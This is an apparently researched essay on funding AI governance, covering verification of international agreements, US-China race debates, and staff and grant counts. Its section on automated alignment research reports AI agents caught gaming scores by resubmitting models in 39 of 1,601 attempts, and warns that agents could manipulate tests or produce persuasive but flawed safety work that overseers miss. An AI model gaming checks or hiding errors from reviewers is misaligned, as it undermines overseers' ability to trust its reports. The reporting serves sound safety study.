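Verification needs the most new engineering. Baker and colleagues consider rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that a country's declared projects follow the rules and that it has no undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews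 with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

The methods that use people need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. Those that use equipment could give stronger evidence, but a cheating state could probably get around them until engineers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every difficulty they found, but many of the devices don't exist yet and the paper had not been formally peer-reviewed.

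The main reply is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2024) of MIRI. They agree that many of the ideal technical methods aren't yet feasible, but think physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. With enough political will, governments could then reach an ambitious agreement before the better technology exists.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks treaties must wait for more technical work. But inspectors from a rival state might steal secrets, so governments need a lot of political will to let them in. Devices that check compliance without revealing a company's models or code would make an agreement easier to accept. Marsh similarly argues that a small investment in verification would widen the range of deals both countries could accept. He also thinks the work is urgent, because China is building up its own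 chip supply chain and the global number of chips keeps growing. He would start with a registry of AI chips, which the United States could begin on its own using its intelligence agencies.

Reuel and colleagues warn against expecting too much from such tools. Many that they list are speculative, and some could do harm. Hardware that lets a government monitor the largest AI projects might also let it spy on people using the same chips for legitimate purposes. Even solving every problem on their list would not settle the political questions.

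### Not knowing which policies help

A policy campaign can succeed and still make things worse. Funders have worried about this for years, and it was one reason they hesitated to spend more on policy.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* in 2020. In it, he said he didn't know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He also didn't know whether faster AI progress would be good or bad overall. He called this "sign uncertainty", because achieving a goal might have a positive or negative effect.

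He explained the cost with an example in which a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. On average it produces 40 units, at $25,000 each. To extend his example with invented numbers, suppose the 40% splits into a 25% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of 100 units of harm. The grant is still as likely to have an effect, but the average falls to 25 − 15 = 10 units, a quarter of what it was, at $100,000 each.

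By April 2023 Muehlhauser thought much had changed. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023) listed measures he expected to reduce existential risk, including licences for large collections of chips, independent safety tests, incident reports and emergency off switches for data centres. He still warned that none had received enough scrutiny and that any might do harm. His own view of subsidies for American chipmaking and AI research had reversed in a year. He had weakly favoured them, but now weakly expected them to be harmful, partly because they might bring powerful AI sooner.

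All twelve ideas were for the American government. Muehlhauser deliberately left out new international agreements and institutions. He thought the world needed global regulation, but he had not seen a proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective. He suggested that the United States act first and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it had with its October 2022 controls on chip exports. Those controls were aimed at China, so they are weak evidence that the same approach could persuade China to restrain itself. The new clarity was mostly about domestic policy and helped arms-race policy much less.

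The same funder has since expressed more confidence about policy in general, but doesn't claim to have settled the question. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser's 2020 questions, then describe wider agreement about the worst risks, new evidence from existing models and more opportunities for donors. They still see substantial uncertainty, so they fund both technical methods and policy work, including research on international institutions. They also think it very important for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI, and some possible agreements with China would conflict with that goal.

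In a later forum comment, posted as lukeprog, Muehlhauser credited most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included export controls, a draft European code of practice and some technical safety work. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Muehlhauser's team now has "International Policy" in its name, now that Watney has taken over most of the American work. Coefficient Giving has also advertised for a China specialist to support useful cooperation between China and the West. It once found it hard to name a good policy goal, but it now has staff looking for good grants in arms-race policy.

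Given this uncertainty, Watney favors building institutions that can learn and change course, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that assesses AI progress. He says it could carry out its part of the government's AI plan for about $84 million a year, and he sees essentially no downside. Marsh is unsure about many policies, including export controls, because a stronger American position might push China to negotiate or might make the United States less interested in a deal. But he is fairly confident about giving the government more expertise on AI and preparing to verify an agreement, which wouldn't commit anyone to signing one.

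Technical research could also turn out to do more harm than good. In the reversal over training data that Watney describes, the advice that changed was technical. Muehlhauser also cautioned that government funding for alignment research can widen the gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them if officials define the topics too loosely. The argument from uncertainty is therefore strongest against lobbying for one particular international rule now. It gives a donor much less reason to choose technical safety research over verification, which keeps more options open.

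### AI agents as alignment researchers

All these arguments assume that people will do the technical research. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment was held back by having too few human researchers to test its promising ideas. They built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Chen and colleagues then tried a similar approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

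For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. They began by surveying the research literature. Each agent then proposed a training method and wrote it up, and a separate AI monitor checked the code for cheating. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, shared the result with the other agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The rules barred agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on the test questions.

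The score measured how much of the gap between a model's starting result and a perfect result a method closed. If a model starts at 0.40 on a test with a maximum of 1, and training raises it to 0.85, the method has closed 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests per fault and combined them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values together before taking a root, so one test without improvement reduced a method's whole score to zero. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

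According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favored the agents, because the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20% on average,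 but also that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could manipulate the tests. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better. The agents can improve a score once somebody has built a good test, but some dangerous faults may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built one.

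### More research per dollar, or less need for researchers

On one reading, the study favours technical research because a donor who can't find enough good researchers can now pay for agents. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour in fees for using the AI model, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. At those prices, five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960, while one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. Neither figure includes the chips used for training.

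Cheaper research doesn't necessarily make the next dollar more valuable, though. Suppose progress is proportional to the logarithm of the amount of research, and each dollar now buys *a* times as much research as before. If the field spends M dollars, progress is k ln(aM), which equals k ln a + k ln M. The first term is a one-off gain for the whole field, and the next dollar still adds k/M. That dollar buys more research, but so does everyone else's money, so the field has already used more of its best ideas. The next dollar becomes more valuable only if returns diminish more slowly than the logarithm, or if the donor can use agents that other funders can't. AI companies are better placed than donors to use such agents, since they own the models and many of the chips.

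The other reading is that an extra person now does less good in technical research than in policy. The study has some direct evidence for this. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs with a human idea and let the agents in another 30 choose their own, and both groups did about equally well. If human and machine research are interchangeable, the field is effectively much larger, so under diminishing returns each new researcher adds less. Nobody has shown a similar fall in the value of a person who can win a minister's trust, and Segerie expected this difference between research and policy.

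But agents haven't replaced every kind of technical researcher. People chose the ten faults and created the tests. People also wrote most of the literature that the agents relied on. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published approach. The agents in both groups of runs had read that literature, so the comparison shows only that having a human choose the starting point added nothing.

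*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) explains why human judgment may still matter. Many important tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise because they have no clear test of success. Agents could produce convincing work on such tasks with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then feel sure that a dangerous system was safe. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, now leads Resolution, an alignment research organisation that received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million.

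So the study is a reason for someone whose main skill is improving a model's score on existing tests to consider policy work. It is a much weaker reason for someone who can discover new faults, design tests that agents can't game, or find the mistakes in a persuasive safety argument. As agents produce more research, these people will have more of it to check. Their tests could also help governments decide what an agreement should forbid.

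## The case that more work on "the race" could do harm

Critics of arms-race policy work mostly accept that the field is small, but they doubt that its overall effect is good. An official who learns that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons may decide that her own country should build it first. Muehlhauser's worry about "sign uncertainty", or not knowing whether an intervention will help or harm, is more serious here than in domestic regulation because a rival state can react.

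In the logarithmic model, the benefit of an extra dollar is k/R, where k is tractability and R is existing spending. If the critics are right that the work does more harm than good, k is negative, and a smaller R makes the next dollar more harmful. Low spending is therefore a reason to give only if a donor has some confidence that k is positive.

### Races against nobody

Political scientists don't assume that every arms race is a mistake. Glaser (2004) argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that a state should arm, even at some risk of provoking a war, if a buildup is the best way to protect itself. A buildup that doesn't fit the state's situation, which Glaser calls suboptimal arming, leaves the state less secure and makes war unnecessarily likely.

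In 2022, Belfield and Ruhl applied this idea to new technologies in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In the late 1950s, leading American experts pushed for a crash missile programme because they believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use its lead for blackmail or a first strike. A 1961 intelligence estimate then put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. The programme had hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

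Belfield and Ruhl's other example is the Manhattan Project. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a Nazi atomic bomb, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were still right to push for the project, given how little they knew about the German effort. So a sprint can be reasonable when it starts and still turn out to be unnecessary.

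Two cases are too few to show how often such fears are wrong, and Belfield and Ruhl accept that some sprints are justified. They want governments to gather better intelligence about rivals and assess it soberly, especially in AI, where progress is easy to fake. Their criticism is of alarmism, and it gives donors a reason to *fund* careful research on what rivals are doing.

The phrase "arms race" can also mislead people into underestimating threats. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security outlet, opponents of a larger American nuclear force use the metaphor to suggest an endless loop of action and reaction, and this could stop Congress from seeing real threats.

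### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks the opponent in the AI race is also mostly imaginary. In his 2025 paper on the subject, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance a fiction in significant respects. He argues that the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mainly between American companies. He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that the country's leaders have not made it a national target but want AI to spread through the economy and raise growth.

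One of his co-authors writes in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does, but only in a cautious line about exploring ways to develop it. The article adds that the government has not tried to concentrate the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do want AGI, but they spend far less than American ones.

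Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. A secret programme might not show up in this evidence, and the Chinese government could change its mind quickly. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could prompt that change.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe how this might happen through the security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's faster investment as a sign of hostile intent. *Transformer* reports one small piece of evidence. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the White House's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

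But the critics' two main claims, that China isn't racing to AGI and that talk of a race could cause one, are in tension. American politicians and companies have talked about an AI race with China since 2017. If China still isn't racing to AGI, that talk has had little of the self-fulfilling effect the critics fear. They can answer that the effect is slow, or that Beijing will respond once AGI looks closer, but so far this is only a prediction.

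There is better evidence that race talk does damage inside the United States. Opponents of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian safety bill, ran a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Senator Ted Cruz has used the race to argue against European-style rules, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "deregulation sacrifice" that such arguments have encouraged. AI companies would presumably have opposed regulation anyway, so it's hard to know how much difference this argument made. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, the military historian Lawrence Freedman describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real geopolitical need can.

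The public seems less easily swayed. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June, and only 22% said it was not too or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Yet according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result.

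An older experiment, described in GovAI's 2019 report *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested how warnings about a race affect opinion. Researchers told every respondent that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short article urging the United States to stay ahead. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking with an appeal to common humanity. Only Musk's warning changed opinions much, lowering agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%.

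This is mildly reassuring for advocates, since neither warning made people keener to arm. But every group had already read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that claim. Defence officials may also react differently from the public.

### Information that might start a race

Drawing attention to an AI arms race could be an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik reported a friend's worry that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments would take it seriously and start racing sooner, leaving safety researchers less time. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American military might try to prevent dangerous AI. They thought it wouldn't, because holding back would make it more likely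 that a foreign power developed it first.

Tomasik also mentioned the "unilateralist's curse". If many people have the same risky information and each decides alone whether to publish it, the person who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. He suggested that advocates could promote international cooperation without mentioning AI if open discussion proved too dangerous.

He still thought the danger was small, because films had already made super-powerful AI familiar and nobody could contain the idea. He argued that governments would have to understand the technology before they could verify limits on it, and that a concrete account of a race is a better argument for cooperation than a general wish for harmony. He had also never heard analysts of other arms races worry about discussing them in public, though he noted that the people who worry most may be the ones who stay quiet.

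His other reason is weaker now. He expected governments to consider the problem decades before strong AI was feasible, while most research was public and a country would lose little by waiting, so they could negotiate calmly. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within ten years, and companies keep important methods secret. An official who first takes the idea seriously today has less time to negotiate and more reason to panic.

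On the other hand, there is hardly anything left to conceal, since Donald Trump has already proclaimed that whoever wins AI wins. Detailed information about who is ahead and by how much might still be hazardous. *Information Hazards in AI Races* presents a formal model by researchers at UCLA in which making capabilities public improves welfare if the race is not very decisive, which roughly means that a small lead doesn't settle who wins. That result matters for anyone who plans to publish estimates of Chinese and American progress, but an advocate can't use it to decide whether to mention the race at all.

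### The argument for winning

Some AI policy work aims to win the race. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made American dominance its main goal and called for removing regulatory barriers. People who worry about catastrophic risk have also argued for an American or democratic lead, and their reasons are harder to dismiss.

The argument starts from the possibility that no agreement will come in time. Somebody will then build superintelligence first, and if the United States holds back, it may be a government with fewer scruples that does so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, feared that such a government could use it to make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues disagree with his strategy but call this fear reasonable.

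A lead could also make the technology safer. A developer that is two years ahead when it discovers a dangerous fault can spend six months fixing it and still be first, while one that is only two weeks ahead can't stop to fix it without falling behind. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" parts of its lead in this way, then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. This bears directly on Segerie's complaint that companies under pressure don't use the safety measures they know.

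Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar strategy in a 2024 essay. As *Transformer* summarises it, an alliance of democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. The alliance would offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies, and those that refused would face its superior military power.

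If AI systems become good at improving AI, even a short lead could become a lasting one, and a country that came second might never catch up. In Glaser's terms, a democracy's situation would then call for building up, and it would be a mistake to hold back. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps goes further and argues that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable.

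Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Competitors can also train their models on a leading model's outputs. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If leads last only a few months, the leader has little time to benefit from them. *Against racing to AGI* similarly questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers.

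The winner might also not spend its lead on safety. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A government that believes this will use a longer lead to go faster. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help an American dictator, and that China might attack before the United States gained that monopoly. They find such an attack hard to imagine in ordinary circumstances, but easier to imagine if Beijing could see that American AI was improving itself rapidly.

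If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, though, Aschenbrenner's argument supports slowing down now. The United States would already have a lead over a rival that isn't racing to build AGI, and could start using that lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese government to start taking AGI seriously, so he would probably want to save the lead for later. Much of their disagreement is therefore about China's future behaviour.

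### One policy, opposite scores

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Muehlhauser counted these controls as progress on the worst AI risks, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke count them among the obstacles to cooperation on those risks.

For someone who wants a democratic lead, the chip controls are close to the best policy available. Factories are much harder to copy than ideas, and Arbel and Tokson themselves cite the most advanced chipmaking machines as an example of a lead that has lasted for decades. Fewer chips should slow Chinese progress and so give American developers more time to be careful. Amodei has called for tighter controls on these grounds.

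Others who want the United States to win think the controls are a mistake. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. The Trump administration later allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China with conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing, although Sacks defended such sales as a way to win.

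People who want to end the race worry that Beijing could see the controls as a declaration of hostility. The controls also separate the two economies, which reduces what each side would lose from a confrontation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite American experts who think the controls have made it harder to work with China on AI governance. But *Transformer* reported in 2026 that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, so the controls haven't ruled out contact, though nobody knows how much further talks would have gone without them.

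A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how small changes could determine whether export controls raise or lower the risk of AI takeover. Greenblatt's newer estimates put that risk at 45% with roughly today's safety efforts and 19% under a strong international agreement. Suppose export controls lower the chance of that agreement from 10% to 8%. That raises the overall risk by 0.02 × 26, or 0.52 percentage points. To offset this, the longer American lead would have to reduce the risk in the other 92% of cases by about 0.57 points, from 45% to roughly 44.4%. Neither effect could be detected with existing evidence. And if controls push China to negotiate, as Marsh thinks they might, the first effect would also lower the risk.

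A donor can therefore pay for a policy that other people with the same fears consider harmful. *Transformer*'s article names two research organisations, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND, among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. Coefficient Giving, which is also *Transformer*'s main funder, funded both because of its concern about global catastrophes. Before funding a group that works on "US-China AI competition", a donor should at least find out whether the group wants chip controls tightened or loosened, and why.

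### If safety advocates stay silent

Defenders of policy work on the arms race can accept much of this and still think that withdrawing would be worse. Leading politicians of both American parties already talk about beating China, so if a few worried researchers went silent, the subject would stay public and be left to people who want to develop AI faster. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour its agenda. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times.

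Some of these claims need checking. According to a *New Yorker* report that *Transformer* cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Researchers who read Chinese and follow Chinese policy can help officials judge such claims. Their work could still add to the pressure to race if they found that China was rushing to build AGI, but officials would then be reacting to a real programme.

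This defence also weakens the case for raising awareness. If talk of a race is already everywhere, one more report will probably do little harm, but it may also do little good. A campaign that tells defence officials how much power AI could give them still carries the risk that Tomasik's friend described. Verification research carries much less of that risk, since equipment for checking a rival's data centres does little to help a country build better AI.

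## How much money and how many people each kind of work has

Critics and supporters of arms-race policy both assume the field is small. The best-known counts cover AI governance as a whole, which employed about 500 people in 2025, compared with about 600 in technical safety. By those figures, policy is hardly more neglected than technical research. But only a small share of the 500 work on rivalry between states, and that work probably gets a small share of the money too. Estimating these shares takes some guesswork, because most funders don't report this work separately.

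### Counting staff

The estimates of 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff come from Stephen McAleese, who published them in September 2025. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, so the ratio of technical to non-technical staff fell from 3:1 to about 1.2:1. Google Scholar profiles also suggest that governance grew quickly. In 2022 he found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest, and by 2025 there were over 300.

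McAleese's figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time people count as one. He used an AI search tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications and made what he called an intuitive guess at how many people worked on safety. His first version had 620 people at active technical organisations and 489 at non-technical ones. After readers pointed out errors, including a research group he had entered twice, he revised the figures to 604 and 500.

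Readers also thought McAleese had missed a lot of people. His method finds organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it leaves out academics who do similar work under another name, and it probably misses many people at Chinese institutes. One reader noticed that he kept revising his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers might be 1.5 to 2 times his estimate. With 500 policy staff, that would mean 1.8 to 2.4 technical researchers for each policy worker.

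The policy list, by contrast, counts too many people. It credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, with 25 people, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The largest entry is the European AI Office, with 50 people, whose job is to apply European law. The nearly equal headcounts for 2025 are therefore uncertain, and a ratio of at least two technical researchers to each policy worker would fit the evidence about as well.

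His growth rates are even less reliable. He estimated that technical staff grew by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%, but he assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it is now. For instance, he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010 onwards. The rates therefore mostly reflect the founding of new organisations rather than hiring by existing ones.

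The list does not separate out arms-race policy, but three of the organisations on it work mainly on dialogue between countries or on international institutions: the Safe AI Forum (8 people), the Beijing-based Concordia AI (8) and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva (10). Together they have 26 people, or one for every 23 technical researchers.

At least 26 people work on arms-race policy. The true number is higher because larger groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have some staff who study relations between the United States and China, and RAND isn't on the list at all. If one in five of the other policy staff did such work (an invented share), the total would be close to 120, and technical research would still have five times as many people.

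### Advocates and climate campaigners

Jason Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates in American AI governance in 2025, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He classified people mostly by job title, counting a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He split the time of managers and support staff between the two groups. He excluded government employees, most professors, technical alignment researchers, and anyone who seemed to want no regulation.

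He didn't publish the list of names, because many organisations prefer not to be known for working on catastrophic risk, so outsiders can't easily check his count. He also left out the ten staff of his own advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, because he expected it to run out of money, as it later did. Including them would have lowered the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 3.1. To answer the objection that researchers also do some advocacy, he assumed they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals. That gave roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8 to 1.

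In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie applies Green-Lowe's share for the United States to McAleese's figure for the world, and says that only about a fifth of the 500 people in AI governance are trying to persuade anyone. The share is similar under McAleese's own categories. The organisations he labelled "advocacy" had 79 people, or 16% of the total, though they include the AI Futures Project, which mainly writes forecasts and scenarios. On that count there are about eight technical researchers for every person at an advocacy group.

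Segerie also compares the field with climate policy. By the COP30 summit in 2025, the UN climate convention had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers, and one network of climate groups had more than 2,500 members. McAleese's first list had 45 non-technical AI safety organisations. Segerie knows of fewer than five core AI safety organisations that deal with the UN even part of the time.

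He admits that the comparison is loose, since the climate observers include industry groups and charities of every kind. Any organisation that applied and qualified could become a climate observer, whereas McAleese listed only groups he judged to be working on AI safety. A closer match might be the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, although some of those came from governments. That would shrink the gap from a factor of 87 to about 2.5.

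Even the larger gap doesn't show that policy is more neglected than research, because technical AI safety also looks tiny beside climate work.

### The largest funders

Coefficient Giving supplies most of the philanthropic money. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it expected to commit over $1 billion that year, and it had committed $352 million in August alone.

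The $160 million for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's alignment organisation, is nearly as much as the funder committed to this whole category in 2024. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years. An institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety got $10 million, which was approved 12 days after the first conversation.

Fieldbuilding means training, events and other support for people entering a field. It can produce policy experts as well as engineers, so the billion isn't all for technical research. But the category leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving classes as policy, and Coefficient Giving gave no matching total for those. The post mentions a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts AI progress, but doesn't specify which total includes it. McAleese also had trouble classifying Epoch and put it on both of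 his lists, with 5 technical and 20 non-technical staff. Green-Lowe left it out.

Other funders are growing quickly too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a grantmaking platform and last updated on 1 November, gives these estimates for AI safety:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
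| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Four smaller funders | about $7m | about $33m |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million and $1.85 billion. Some money appears twice, because funders give to one another. The 2026 figures are also partly targets. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants by November, and Manifund notes that another foundation once announced $20 million a year for AI safety but seems never to have given it.

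Fewer people control this money than you might expect from the number of funders. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient Giving's budget. Moskovitz also contributed $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded the rest. If Coefficient Giving's staff decided that arms-race policy should get another $100 million, the field could stop being neglected within a year or so.

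Policy work can also be awkward for a funder to support. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5 million to $6 million a year in small grants, closed in August 2026. Its managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over several kinds of grants, including those close to policy. Its successor will fund both technical safety and governance.

### Splitting grants between research and policy

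Subtracting the $351 million from Manifund's $409 million total for Coefficient Giving's published 2025 grants leaves $58 million, which is not a reliable estimate of policy funding. The $409 million is the sum of two funds, and the second covers catastrophic risks more broadly. The public database also leaves out some of the largest grants, including Resolution's. Grants move between years and categories as well. In two weeks of September 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell by $12 million.

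An earlier check shows that a database can be far from the real total. In October 2024, the forum post *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) reviewed the grants of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and found $28 million for technical safety so far that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The funder now reports $168 million for 2024, six times as much. The later figure covers more kinds of work and two more months, but this may not explain all of the gap.

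*A Genealogy of AI Safety* comes closest to a real split between technical and governance funding. It draws on a hand-built table of 323 events in the field's history. Its itemised grants for 2023 total $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. Governance grants had risen from $0.4 million in 2018, which the post describes as a 46-fold increase.

That increase looks smoother than it was because the post's figures skip 2019. That year, according to the same post, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found CSET, a Washington research centre. The grant was three times the total of all the governance grants listed for 2023. A year's ratio can therefore depend on when one funder approves one large project.

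The 2023 ratio also leaves out fieldbuilding, the biggest category, which accounts for $326 million of the roughly $764 million in itemised grants across all years. This category includes large government programmes, fellowships and funds that pass money on to others. If most of this money supports technical researchers, the true ratio is well above 1.3 to 1.

Some organisations can't be sorted as either technical or policy. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces that a technical lab will grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and also start a technical governance team to work with governments. A database with one label per grant would have to count the whole amount as either technical or policy work. Similarly, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that $29.4 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.2 million went to AI, but doesn't divide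 that sum between research and policy.

Manifund's newer grant database, Trace, may eventually give a better answer, because users can break down funding by cause. It covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. But many entries are estimates. Itemised grants account for only 9% of the $47 million recorded for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes quick grants to fill urgent gaps.

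Individual grants give a rough idea of the difference. Open Philanthropy lists four grants to GovAI between November 2024 and February 2025, totaling $4.4 million. GovAI has about 40 staff by McAleese's count, more than any other non-government body on his policy list. Redwood, where he counted 10 staff, will get about $35 million a year. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which covers international coordination, law, policy and strategy, Coefficient Giving expected most grants to be between $200,000 and $2 million a year.

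Part of that difference arises because technical work costs more per person. Coefficient Giving has encouraged technical grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries, while a policy researcher mostly needs a salary and a travel budget. Comparing dollars will therefore make policy look more neglected than comparing people does. Dollars are the right unit for a donor only if an extra dollar buys a similar amount of useful work in both fields, and it may buy more hours of policy work.

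### Money for work on rival states

The Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister organisation, is the largest funder with an obvious interest in arms-race policy. It pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses contributions from major AI companies and their employees. It funds AI safety and international cooperation in Asia, including China, as well as AI progress, safety and governance in Europe.

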